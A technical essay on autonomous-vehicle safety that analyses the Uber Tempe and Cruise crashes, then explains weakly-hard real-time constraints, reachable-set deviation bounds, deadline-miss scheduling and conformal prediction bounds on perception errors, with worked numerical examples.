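In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, and that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation on 14 January 2025, repeats this as Cruise's statement and gives no test results. Cruise had stopped operating by then, so there will be no road data from its cars to check the claim.

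### Would one better part have been enough?

Better individual parts would probably have helped in both crashes, which makes it harder to blame the interfaces. If Uber's software had classified the woman as a pedestrian from the start, it might have predicted her path from her movement. The prediction software might have done so even with the wrong classification if it had kept her earlier positions, since they led across the road towards the car's lane.

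Uber later simulated the crash with new software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The new software recognised her as a pedestrian at 88 m, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber tested all three changes together, so the simulation doesn't show which one was enough.

Whether the classifier itself failed depends on its specification. If the specification required a stable class for every object within 100 m, the classifier violated it, and the problem lay inside one part. If it required only the best guess from the latest sensor readings, the classifier may have met it, and the fault lay in discarding the object's earlier positions whenever the guess changed.

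The interface is still worth examining because its faults can be easier to fix than a classifier's errors. Nobody knows how to build a classifier that is always right, but Uber could change its software within months so that it stopped discarding position data. The National Academies give an example that matches the Tempe crash almost exactly, in which a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down as it approaches, to give the system a better chance of identifying it. Uber's car first detected the woman at about 107 m, couldn't settle on what she was, and kept its speed almost unchanged for the next four seconds. A planner that responded to this uncertainty could have compensated for the imperfect classifier.

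In the Cruise case, by contrast, the car moved because it had both a wrong diagnosis and a wrong map. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise published, calls the diagnosis the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by Exponent's own account, correcting either error would have kept the car still. With the right diagnosis, the car would have made an emergency stop despite the map error, and with the right map, it would have registered that it was already in an acceptable place to stop. The ranking therefore reflects a judgement about which error was more serious or more fixable. The recall addressed the collision response, which seems the better choice because map errors will happen again.

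Exponent also found that the car's intermittent failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not affect what it did after the impact, because the software responded the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle. A better classifier might have saved the woman in Tempe, but it would not by itself have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, where the collision detector needed an accurate position.

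### How much was the organisation's fault?

The driver's inattention contributed a great deal to the Tempe crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. The driver, an Uber employee, had spent 34% of her driving time looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The investigators described this as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cameras that would have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also removed the second employee who used to ride in each car, and it had no corporate safety plan.

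These failings are consistent with the technical explanation, because Uber's emergency braking depended on the person at the wheel. The design assumed that this person would be alert, much as a controller designed on its own assumes that its estimates are accurate. Uber also had information that its software didn't reflect. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions and were trained to handle this. The prediction software, however, did not treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

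The role of Cruise's management in the accident is harder to judge. The law firm's report, which Cruise published, blames poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, but the company relied on a video to reveal it, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. These failures of disclosure came after the dragging, so they can't have caused it. The firm did not investigate the safety of Cruise's vehicles or its safety processes, so the report doesn't show whether bad management led to the bad design.

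The choice of investigator is another limitation. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors.

Koopman goes further than the law firm and argues that Cruise also needed to change its technology and operating procedures. In his view, the car should have required approval from the company's remote assistance staff before moving again. Staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and at least one of them saw the woman on the bonnet in a short video. If the car had waited a few seconds, a person would have been involved in the decision. Requiring approval seems right for a car that has just hit something it can't identify, but keeping cars stationary after every minor bump would leave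 some of them blocking traffic, which is also dangerous.

### What accidents can't tell us

These cases show that failures between parts occur, but not how often. Both crashes are well known because they badly hurt someone, and investigators could reconstruct them because the cars kept detailed records. If a car misclassifies a pedestrian who happens to step back onto the pavement, there is no crash to investigate.

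Uber's and Cruise's wider records don't separate faults inside a part from faults between parts. Uber listed 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports for Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one.

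Even the number of crashes that injured pedestrians is uncertain. The report Cruise published repeats a company statement that the October crash involved the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but NHTSA counted three pedestrian collisions with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

To estimate how common interface failures are, researchers would need a sample of faults collected without regard to their cause, and a consistent rule for sorting them. The rule may be harder to establish, because two careful people could put the Tempe crash in different categories if they disagreed about what the classifier was supposed to provide.

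The three cases support some parts of the four-part description of autonomous systems better than others. Learned perception was involved in both crashes, and the steering controller was involved in the stuttering-car case, but no account lists the scheduler as a cause. Uber's one-second wait was a deliberate design choice, not a missed deadline. Koopman reports that Exponent's analysis, whose public version has long redactions, found no hardware or software failure. Security mechanisms played no part in any of the cases. These cases are therefore not evidence that missed deadlines or security checks make vehicles dangerous.

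However, the four-part list leaves out prediction, planning, maps and human supervisors, each of which had a role in at least one of the cases.

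## When do missed deadlines make a stable controller unsafe?

No investigator blamed a missed deadline for those accidents, so the evidence that missed deadlines can make a machine unsafe comes from calculations and laboratory tests. The one-number loop from the first section can be checked by hand. A command that arrives on time multiplies the state by 0.65. If the computer applies a command of zero whenever the control task misses its deadline, the state grows by 20% in that period, as it would with no control.

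Suppose the task repeatedly misses three deadlines and then meets the next three. Each cycle of six periods multiplies the state by 1.2³ × 0.65³, or about 0.47, so the loop is stable. But in the first cycle, the state rises from 1 to 1.2, 1.44 and then 1.73 before the first command arrives, exceeding the safety limit of 1.5.

The pattern of missed deadlines causes the danger, rather than their share. If a task alternately misses and meets its deadlines, it still misses half of them, but the state never rises above 1.2. Engineers who want to allow some misses therefore need rules about the pattern as well as the number.

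### Rules for which deadlines a task may miss

*Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosí, 2001) introduced weakly-hard constraints, which limit the pattern of missed deadlines instead of forbidding all misses. *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) lists the four original forms. A constraint can require a minimum number of met deadlines, or of consecutive met deadlines, in any window of a given length. It can also limit the number of misses in any such window, or the number of consecutive misses.

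"At least two hits in every three" and "at most one miss in every three" are the same rule. Some papers' notation gives the number of hits and others' the number of misses, so readers have to check which is meant. The rule applies to any three consecutive periods, wherever the count begins. With 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the sequence 110011 breaks the rule because the second, third and fourth periods contain only one hit, even though each half of the sequence contains two.

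The best way to describe missed deadlines depends on why they happen. Maggio and colleagues, who worked with the car-parts supplier Bosch, report that many industrial products are designed for a processor load above 80% to save money. Methods that guarantee every deadline usually can't achieve such a load, so engineers design for average run times plus a margin. Misses then tend to come in bursts, for example when many interrupts arrive at once. A task may miss most of its deadlines during a burst, so the most useful measure is the largest number of consecutive misses.

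Counting only consecutive misses can make a stable loop look unstable. If the rule for the one-number loop is "no more than three misses in a row", the task may meet one deadline, miss three and repeat. This multiplies the state by 0.65 × 1.2³, or 1.12, every four periods, so the loop is unstable. Under the rule "at least three hits in every six", the task may also miss three in a row, but every block of six periods multiplies the state by 0.47 or less, so the loop is stable. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* also criticizes analyses that count only consecutive misses, and extends the stability calculation to more general rules.

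For a machine with several state variables, each period multiplies the state by one matrix after a hit and another after a miss. Two matrices that each shrink the state when repeated can make it grow when they alternate, so checking each one separately isn't enough. Engineers instead calculate the joint spectral radius, which is the long-run growth factor per period under the worst sequence that the rule allows. If it is below 1, the loop is stable under every allowed sequence. For the one-number loop with at most two misses in a row, the worst sequence has two misses for every hit. It multiplies the state by 0.936 every three periods, or about 0.978 per period, so the loop is stable by a small margin.

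Maggio and colleagues used this measure to prove stability for controllers whose designers had not considered misses, which is useful to a firm with a lot of old control software. But a year later, Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) argued that stability can't be the only test of acceptable behaviour. They studied how well a system performs during a burst of misses and how it recovers afterwards.

### What the computer does after a miss

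The motor needs some command even when the new one isn't ready. Under the "zero" policy the computer applies a command of zero, and under the "hold" policy it repeats the last one. Maggio and colleagues explain that the better choice often depends on the controller's job. When a robot follows a path, the correction is usually zero while it is on the path, so zero is a reasonable guess. When a helicopter holds its height in a steady wind, the last command reflects the effort needed to counter the wind, so repeating it makes more sense.

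The length of the burst matters too. In the one-number loop, let the first command arrive on time and the next three fail:

| Misses so far | State with zero | State with hold | State with perfect parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Two | 0.94 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Three | 1.12 | −0.88 | 0.18 |

Hold is closer to the ideal for the first two misses, but by the third it has pushed the state so far past the target that zero is slightly closer. If the four periods repeat, however, the loop is unstable with zero and stable with hold, which multiplies the state by −0.88 each cycle. The better policy therefore depends on whether the test is stability or distance over these four periods.

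The other decision is what to do with the unfinished computation. The operating system can kill it and start a new one with a fresh measurement, let it finish and skip the next start, or let it finish while the next one waits in a queue. Suppose a control task has a period of 10 ms but takes 12 ms to run. If the system kills every late run, the task never finishes computing a command. If it skips the next start instead, the motor gets a new command every 20 ms, though one based on an older measurement.

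Xu and colleagues compared the policies on linear models of an electrical circuit, a steering motor, an aircraft's pitch and a small racing car. For each model, hold with kill gave the smallest deviation at 91 or more of the test points. Zero with kill did at least as well on the steering motor, and skipping was never the best. They took the limit on misses as given, but the 12 ms example shows that the policy can determine how many deadlines the task misses.

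Killing late tasks is also difficult in practice. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) points out that common operating systems don't provide it. Engineers would have to add their own deadline checks, which use processor time exactly when there is too little. More often, a late controller runs to the end and then waits for its next regular start, which amounts to skipping. The paper adds that most existing design methods for weakly-hard systems still assume killing, because a killed computation has the same effect as a lost network packet and the mathematics for lost packets already existed.

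### Bounding the deviation without trying every pattern

The deviation from the ideal path is easy to calculate for one known pattern of hits and misses. In the opening example it is 1.45, since the state reaches 1.73 when it should be 0.27. A weakly-hard constraint rules out some of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns over 100 periods, but a proof of safety still has to cover the rest. Even a rule against two misses in a row leaves about 9 × 10²⁰, far too many to check one by one, and every extra period multiplies the number by about 1.6.

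Xu and colleagues avoid this by following sets of states instead of single paths. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system could be in under the stated uncertainties. Here the only uncertainty is which deadlines the task misses. The following steps apply one of their methods to the one-number loop, with zero commands and at most two misses in a row.

1. Keep a separate set of states for each number of misses since the last hit. At the start, the state is 1 and there are no recent misses.
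2. Multiply every set by 0.65 to find where a hit would lead, and put the results in the "no miss" set.
3. Multiply the "no miss" and "one miss" sets by 1.2 to find where a further miss would lead, and move the results along by one set. After two misses the rule allows only a hit.
4. When several sets lead to the same place, replace them with the smallest interval that contains them all.
5. Measure the distance from the ideal state to the farthest state in any set. The largest distance over all periods is the bound on the deviation.

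| Period | No miss since last hit | One miss | Two misses | Ideal state | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.2 | None | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.44 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.18 to 0.61 | 0.33 to 1.12 | 0.61 to 1.12 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.12 to 0.73 | 0.21 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 1.35 | 0.12 | 1.23 |

The gap between the state and the ideal path peaks at 1.23 in the second burst of misses and never gets larger in later periods. The state itself is highest in the first burst, at 1.44, but by the fifth period the ideal path has nearly reached zero, so a slightly lower state is farther from it. Each period takes the same amount of work, so the time needed grows linearly with the number of periods instead of exponentially.

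The bound is exact in this example because one pattern (two misses, a hit and two more misses) leads to 1.35. With several state variables the bound is usually too high, because the software encloses the possible states in a box that also includes combinations that never occur. If one pattern puts a car 1 m to the left and pointing straight ahead, and another puts it on its line but turned to the left, the box also contains a car that is both 1 m to the left and turned to the left. The calculation then carries this imaginary car forward, and the boxes can grow without limit even when the real system is stable. In one comparison that allowed three misses in a row, this method gave a finite bound only for the electrical circuit.

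Another of their methods reduces the problem by following every allowed pattern exactly for a short stretch, drawing boxes only at the end, and then repeating the process from those boxes. Longer stretches give tighter bounds, but the analysis time grows exponentially with their length. This was the only method that gave bounds for all four models, although some settings needed stretches so long that the analysis took more than an hour.

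### The model racing car

Xu and colleagues applied this last method to the F1Tenth, a small autonomous racing car that many research groups use. They analysed a linear model of it and did not drive a real one. The model describes a car going almost straight ahead, with a sampling period of 20 ms. Its state consists of the sideways position y and the heading θ, and u is the steering command:

y[k+1] = y[k] + 0.13θ[k] + 0.02559u[k]

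θ[k+1] = θ[k] + 0.3937u[k]

u[k] = −(0.2935y[k−1] + 0.4403θ[k−1])

As under Logical Execution Time, the command uses the previous period's measurement. The published chapter omits the minus sign in the last equation, but the loop needs it to be stable. Without it, a car to the left of its line would steer farther left, and its error would eventually grow by about 21% a period. With the minus sign and no missed deadlines, the error eventually shrinks by about 10% a period.

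The safety margin was 0.01, which is about a centimetre if the whole gap is sideways. After a miss, the computer killed the task and applied a command of zero. Xu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the joint spectral radius and another on the deviation:

| Misses allowed in a row | Joint spectral radius | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.944 | 0.0070 |
| Two | 0.959 | 0.0169 |

Both versions are stable and the stability measure hardly changes, but the bound on the deviation more than doubles and exceeds the safety margin. An engineer who checked only stability would have little reason to prefer one rule over the other.

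The upper bound of 0.0070 on the deviation is below the margin of 0.01, which proves that the modelled car is safe with one miss at a time. The figure of 0.0169 is also an upper bound, so the true deviation could still be below 0.01, and the calculation proves neither safety nor danger. Proving danger would require finding an allowed pattern of misses that takes the car more than 0.01 from its ideal path.

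The bound for two misses may be too high, because the software followed all patterns exactly for 16 periods at a time and the largest gap appeared in period 23, after it had drawn its first boxes. The bound for one miss peaked in period 22 and may also be too high, but that doesn't matter because it is already below the margin. For two misses, the team could try longer exact stretches or search for a harmful pattern before redesigning.

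### Building a schedule that misses deadlines on purpose

Once engineers know which patterns of missed deadlines a controller tolerates, they can plan the misses. The four-task schedule by Xu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does this on a processor that has room for only two tasks in each period. The first task repeats the pattern 110, the second 010, the third 101 and the fourth 001. The processor runs tasks 1 and 3 in the first period, tasks 1 and 2 in the second, and tasks 3 and 4 in the third, so it is never idle.

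Whether this is safe depends on the four machines. Suppose that each is a copy of the one-number loop and receives a zero command when its task doesn't run:

| Task | Pattern | Highest state after the start | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 010 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 101 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 001 | 1.44 | 1.23 |

All four tasks stay below the limit of 1.5, so half the processor capacity needed for hard deadlines is enough. Tasks 2 and 4 both meet one deadline in three, but task 4 strays farther because its first command comes later. With a safety margin of 1.1 on the deviation, task 4 would fail but task 2 would still pass.

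Finding such a schedule by trial and error takes too long when there are many tasks, so Xu and colleagues divide the search into stages. First, they take each controller separately and consider every stretch length up to a chosen maximum. For each length, they increase the number of required hits from one until the bound on the deviation falls within the safety margin. The result is a list of rules that keep the controller's deviation within that margin, such as "one hit in every two" or "two in every four".

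They then turn each list into a finite automaton, a diagram of the histories that matter and the moves between them. For the rule "at least two hits in every three", the diagram needs to record only whether the last miss was one period ago, two periods ago or longer. A miss is allowed only in the third case and otherwise leads to a dead end.

Finally, they combine the diagrams. Each position in the combined diagram gives the current history of every task, and each move says which tasks run next. They delete moves that run more tasks than the processor can handle and moves that lead to dead ends. If a route through the remaining moves can continue forever, it must eventually revisit a position, because there are only finitely many, and the resulting loop is a repeating schedule. If no such route exists, no schedule satisfies the rules, though a better bound might still add rules that make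 one possible.

Real controllers often have different periods, so engineers must first choose a common one. In a test with five automotive models, Xu and colleagues found no safe schedule with a common period of 15 ms, because only one task fitted into each period. They found one at 28 ms with the original feedback gains, and one at 40 ms only after calculating new gains. A longer period makes each controller perform worse but lets more tasks run in each period, so neither the control engineers nor the embedded engineers could have chosen it well on their own. Xu and colleagues found safe schedules even when the tasks' total utilization at their original periods was above 100%, which makes it impossible to meet every deadline.

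### Statistical testing with five controllers

Bounds that are too high make this search fail because they remove safe rules. Xu and colleagues therefore tried estimating the deviation from random samples. The software draws a few patterns that satisfy a rule and takes the largest deviation as its first guess. It then draws many more. If any of these has a larger deviation, that deviation becomes the new guess and the test starts again. The software stops when the sample gives strong evidence that at least 99% of randomly drawn patterns stay within the guess.

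In a small example with five periods and at least one deadline met in any three consecutive periods, the first two sampled patterns gave an estimate of 0.0482 for the largest deviation. A later pattern gave 0.3157, and none exceeded that. Only 24 patterns satisfy the rule over five periods, and checking them all confirms that 0.3157 is the largest deviation. Over 100 periods, there are too many patterns to check. The sample may miss the worst pattern if it is rare, so the estimate doesn't prove a limit on the deviation.

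For the main test, the researchers modelled five systems whose controllers share one processor. It can run two of the five tasks in each period of 20 ms. They compared sampling with the earlier method, which followed all patterns exactly for 15 periods at a time. The table gives the results for the rule closest to each system's part of the final schedule:

| System | Safety margin | Bound from the earlier method | Estimate from sampling | Deviation under the final schedule |
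|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuit | 0.07 | 0.0656 | 0.0656 | 0.0092 |
| F1Tenth car | 0.56 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| Electric motor | 0.1 | 0.0546 | 0.0546 | 0.157 |
| Car suspension | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Cruise control | 0.06 | 0.0712 | 0.0138 | 0.00578 |

The earlier method found no schedule. Its bounds for the suspension and the cruise control were above the safety margins, so it rejected rules that these systems could probably tolerate. Its bound was about three times the sampled estimate for the suspension and about five times for the cruise control, so a bound above the margin is weak evidence of actual danger.

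Sampling took 13.5 seconds in total and led to a schedule. The earlier method took 748 seconds, about 55 times as long, and failed. It succeeded when the researchers lengthened the exact stretches to 18 periods, but this took 5,328 seconds, which gives the second published figure, a 394-fold speed-up. That figure is the fairer comparison because both methods found a schedule.

The proof of safety rests on a final check of the finished schedule, not on the samples. A finished schedule fixes exactly one pattern for each task, so the software can calculate each system's path and its deviation directly. This check took 8 milliseconds. It should reject a schedule that breaks a safety margin, even if sampling has approved a bad rule. It makes sense to use an unreliable method to find a schedule and a reliable one to check it, because the search is the difficult part.

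However, the table's entry for the electric motor conflicts with the chapter's claim that the schedule passed the final check at the first attempt. The listed deviation is 0.157, which is above the margin of 0.1. It is also almost three times the bound for the rule that the motor's pattern is supposed to satisfy, so at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint. As printed, the results support the safety claim for four of the five systems.

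### What the exact check takes for granted

The check is exact for a linear model with a given starting state, over a limited time, if the computer follows the schedule without error. A real machine can differ in all of these respects.

The F1Tenth model assumes nearly straight driving and becomes less accurate in sharp bends. Xu and colleagues list nonlinear systems among the open problems. The starting state also matters, because in a linear model the deviation is proportional to it. In the earlier example, Task 4 peaks at 1.44 if its machine starts at 1, but if it starts at 1.05 the peak is 1.51, which is over the limit. A designer therefore has to check the worst possible starting state, or a whole set of starting states.

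The test with five controllers covered 100 periods, or two seconds. According to Xu and colleagues, engineers can calculate a time after which further checking of a stable system adds nothing. But this applies only to recovery from one disturbance. If a gust of wind hits the machine during the third second, another recovery begins, possibly at a less favourable point in the schedule.

The most demanding assumption is that the schedule runs exactly as planned. In the four-task example, the processor can run two tasks in a period only if their worst-case execution times are correct, so engineers still have to determine those times even when they plan misses. Planned misses also leave less room for mistakes. If the fourth task overruns in its one period out of three, its machine goes five periods without a command, and the state rises to 2.49. If the same task normally ran in every period, a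 single overrun at the start would raise the state only to 1.2. A designer who uses the machine's whole tolerance to save on processors leaves none for accidental misses or errors in the estimate.

Other subsystems can also use a controller's tolerance for missed deadlines. *REPOSE* (2026), for example, fits security checks into weakly-hard control systems. A team that uses this tolerance for more than one purpose has to count all the misses together.

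Somebody also has to choose the safety margin. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions don't determine it, and that the same deviation may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. They describe SOTERIA, a framework Wilson and colleagues published in 2025, as a way to deal with this. It calculates how late commands can be, then simulates the controller, the machine and its surroundings with those delays. With the same software and delays, a car that strays 30 cm might count as safe on an empty airfield but unsafe beside a concrete barrier.

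### Designing the controller for the misses

The methods described so far test how many missed deadlines a controller designed for perfect timing can tolerate. Seidel and colleagues instead design the controller with the expected misses in mind. The engineer specifies a weakly-hard constraint and what the computer does after a miss, and the method searches for feedback gains that keep the loop stable under every pattern of misses the constraint allows. One version uses fixed gains, and another changes them according to which recent deadlines the task met. They tested both on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to keep a rod balanced upright, and report that these controllers clearly outperformed conventional ones.

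Their method also guarantees a level of performance by limiting the ratio of two sums over all time, the squared errors that the designer cares about and the squared disturbances. A limit on the sum of squared errors also limits the largest single error, because no one term can exceed the total. But that limit can be far above the error that actually occurs, so a designer who has to stay within a stated distance would still want to calculate the deviation.

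If the gain in the one-number loop is raised from 0.55 to 0.9, each command that arrives on time multiplies the state by 0.3. One hit followed by three misses then multiplies it by 0.52 instead of 1.12, so the loop is now stable with up to three misses in a row. But if the three misses come first, the state still grows by a factor of 1.73, because no gain has any effect until a command arrives. For that case the designer needs a different rule for misses or a different policy after them. The higher gain also makes the loop more sensitive to estimation errors, which the controller multiplies by 0.9 instead of 0.55.

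## How do errors and delays in learned perception reach the controller?

An estimation error reaches the machine through the feedback gain. In the one-number loop, the controller multiplies the estimate by 0.55, so an estimate that is 0.1 too high makes the next state 0.055 too low.

How far the machine strays depends on how the perception error varies with time and place. Developers of perception networks often report only the average error on a set of test images, which leaves out most of what a control engineer needs to know.

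### What an average error leaves out

Suppose a test set contains 9,900 pictures taken in clear weather and 100 taken in fog. A network that is 5 cm off in clear weather and 50 cm off in fog has an average error of 5.45 cm. A second network that is 6 cm off in every picture has a worse average, but I'd expect a careful engineer to choose it for a car. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that rare and unsafe situations are underrepresented in the data that networks learn from, so the problem also arises in practice.

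Errors also tend to last, because whatever caused an error in one camera picture is usually still there in the next. At 72 km/h, a vehicle whose camera takes 30 pictures a second moves only 67 cm between pictures, so consecutive pictures show almost the same scene.

The following table uses the one-number loop to show why this matters. In each row, the average size of the error is 0.1 and the machine starts exactly on target.

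| Error in the estimate | Largest distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 0.1, changing direction every period | 0.055 |
| 0.1, always in the same direction | 0.157 |
| 1 in every tenth period, otherwise none | 0.56 |

The worst result is ten times the best with the same average error, but this ranking applies only to this loop. In Lee's simulated lane-keeping car, a jitter of about 2% was probably worse than a steady error of the same size, because the filter inferred speed from changes in position.

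The direction of the error also matters. If the estimate is always 20% too low, the controller receives 0.8 times the true state, and each period multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.76 instead of 0.65. The loop is still stable, but it takes 15 periods instead of 10 to bring the state below 0.02. If the estimate is always 20% too high, the multiplier is 0.54 and the loop settles faster than it would with perfect perception.

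An error in one state variable may do more harm than an error in another. The linear model of the F1Tenth racing car allows a rough comparison. A constant heading error of 1° makes the modelled car settle 2.6 cm from its line, as would a constant position error of 2.6 cm. If a heading error of 3° and a position error of 2 cm push the car in the same direction, it settles about 10 cm away. Halving the position error reduces that by only 1 cm, so the team would gain more by reducing the heading error.

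### Estimates that arrive late

An estimate can be exact when the camera takes the picture and out of date when the controller uses it. If a perfect estimate arrives one period late, the loop becomes

x[k+1] = 1.2x[k] − 0.55x[k−1]

This is the same equation that a full period of delay in the command produced earlier, because it makes no difference here whether the camera or the motor causes the delay. To find how fast the state shrinks, we look for a solution that is multiplied by a fixed number λ every period, which gives λ² − 1.2λ + 0.55 = 0. The roots are complex numbers of magnitude √0.55, or about 0.74, so the state swings back and forth, and each period the swings shrink to about 0.74 of their previous size.

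When the estimate is two periods late, the equation is λ³ − 1.2λ² + 0.55 = 0. Its largest solutions have magnitude 0.99, so the loop is mathematically stable. However, the state rises to 1.44 before the first correction, swings to −1.30, and comes back to 1.26. Fifty periods later the swings are still two-thirds as large, and few people would want to ride in a vehicle that oscillates this way.

| Estimate | Factor per period |
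|---|---|
| Exact and up to date | 0.65 |
| Up to date, always 20% too low | 0.76 |
| Exact, one period late | 0.74 |
| Exact, two periods late | 0.99 |
| Exact, three periods late | 1.08 (unstable) |

By this measure, a perfect estimate that arrives one period late is about as harmful as a fresh estimate that is 20% too low. A perfect estimate two periods late makes the loop settle as slowly as a fresh estimate that is 62% too low. These figures are for a machine whose state grows by 20% per period without control, and the delay would do less harm if the state grew more slowly.

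A controller can partly compensate for the delay if the age of the estimate is available. It can use a model of the machine and a record of its own commands to calculate x[k] from x[k−1] and u[k−1], then act on the result. But the calculation can't include a gust of wind that arrived after the picture was taken. It also enlarges any error in the old estimate, from 0.1 to 0.12 after one period and 0.144 after two. The age of an estimate varies on a busy processor, so every picture needs an accurate time stamp.

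### How an error bound becomes a reachable set

A proof of safety needs a limit on the estimation error rather than a typical value. Suppose the error e[k] in the one-number loop is never larger than ε in either direction. Then

x[k+1] = 0.65x[k] − 0.55e[k]

If the state is within a distance r[k] of its ideal path in one period, it is within r[k+1] = 0.65r[k] + 0.55ε in the next, because the loop shrinks the old uncertainty and the new error adds to it. With ε = 0.1 and a known starting state, r grows from 0 to 0.055, 0.091, 0.114 and 0.129, and approaches 0.55ε/(1 − 0.65), or 0.157. This limit matches the steady error that a constant error produces in the first table, so a constant error is the worst case for this loop.

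At a gain of 0.9, a single error shifts the state farther, but the same formula gives a lower limit of 0.129 because the loop removes old uncertainty more quickly.

For a machine with several variables, the set of possible states grows in the same way:

X[k+1] = (Φ − ΓK)X[k] ⊕ ΓKE

Here X[k] is the reachable set, K is the row of feedback gains, and E is the set of possible estimation errors. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The first term is the old set after the loop has acted on it, and the second is the enlargement that perception errors cause in every period.

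Xu and colleagues measure the resulting set by its diameter, the largest distance between any two states in it, and take the maximum diameter over the whole period. The error can be zero, so the set always contains the ideal path, and the deviation from that path can't exceed the diameter. In the example, the diameter approaches 0.314 and the deviation approaches 0.157.

Perception errors are often stated as percentages. If the error in the one-number loop is at most 20% of the true state, a state of 1 leads to a state between 0.54 and 0.76 after one period. The range of possible states is widest after the second period, at 0.286, and then shrinks towards zero. A method that assigns every state in the range the largest state's possible error gives a maximum width of 0.329, which is safe but larger than necessary.

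Modelling perception error as a percentage of the deviation from the target is less safe close to the target, because 20% of a near-zero deviation is also near zero. A real camera can still be several centimetres off when the car is exactly on the centre line. A percentage error therefore makes perception look most accurate where a well-controlled car spends most of its time.

### Measuring the bound with conformal prediction

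Nobody can work out the largest error that a neural network could make on every possible picture. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a bound from recorded errors instead, together with a probability that the bound will hold. In its simplest form for a control loop, it works like this:

1. Run the system many times and record both the true and the estimated states.
2. Keep only the largest estimation error from each run.
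3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. With N runs and a target of 95%, choose the one in position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up.

With 99 runs, the bound is the 95th smallest of the runs' largest errors. If a new run comes from the same source as the others, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore within the bound. The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change any of the probabilities. It holds for any network and any distribution of errors. Errors within a run may depend on one another, since the method uses only the largest error from each run.

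A single bound on perception error must cover the hardest stretch of road, so it is looser than necessary everywhere else. One remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each moment of the run. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, instead divide the possible states into regions and calculate a bound for each, because perception errors often depend more on where the machine is than on how long it has been running.

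Using more regions makes each region's error bound more conservative, because all the bounds must hold together with 95% probability and the regions have to share the permitted 5% chance of failure. With 1,500 runs that all pass through every region, a single bound would be the 75th-largest error. If seven regions share the 5% equally, each gets about 0.7%, and its bound is the tenth-largest error in that region. A search algorithm therefore has to choose boundaries that separate easy regions from hard ones well enough to make up for the more conservative bounds. It gives more weight to regions that the machine visits often, and to the start of the run, because early uncertainty has more time to grow.

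### Two tests of the region method

Waite and colleagues ran their test on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One neural network estimated the car's position from a picture, and a second used that estimate and the car's true speed to choose the thrust. The researchers recorded 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 to test them.

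On a track 1.8 units long, a single bound for all positions gave a reachable set up to 0.939 wide, which is useless because it covers half the track. Separate bounds for two well-chosen regions reduced the largest width to about 0.456, and seven regions reduced it to 0.115. Seven regions of equal width gave 0.203, so the choice of boundaries also mattered. Bounds that varied with time gave 0.225. But the best region method took about five times as long to compute as the time-based one, because a reachable set that straddles a boundary splits into branches that the software has to follow separately.

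In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) let the time-based method use up to 200 runs instead of 100 to tune its bounds. Its largest set shrank from 0.225 to 0.177, which was still larger than the region method's 0.115.

They also modelled a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner. A network used 21 laser distance readings to estimate the car's heading and its distance from the intended path, and a filter combined successive estimates. The controller always steered fully left or fully right, 15° either way. As with Mountain Car, they used 4,000 runs, half of them for testing. Each run lasted 50 steps, or five seconds. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner, where the car also came closest to the wall.

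The table compares the region method with the time-based method, using the version of each that gave the smallest total size:

| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Computing time (hours) | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |

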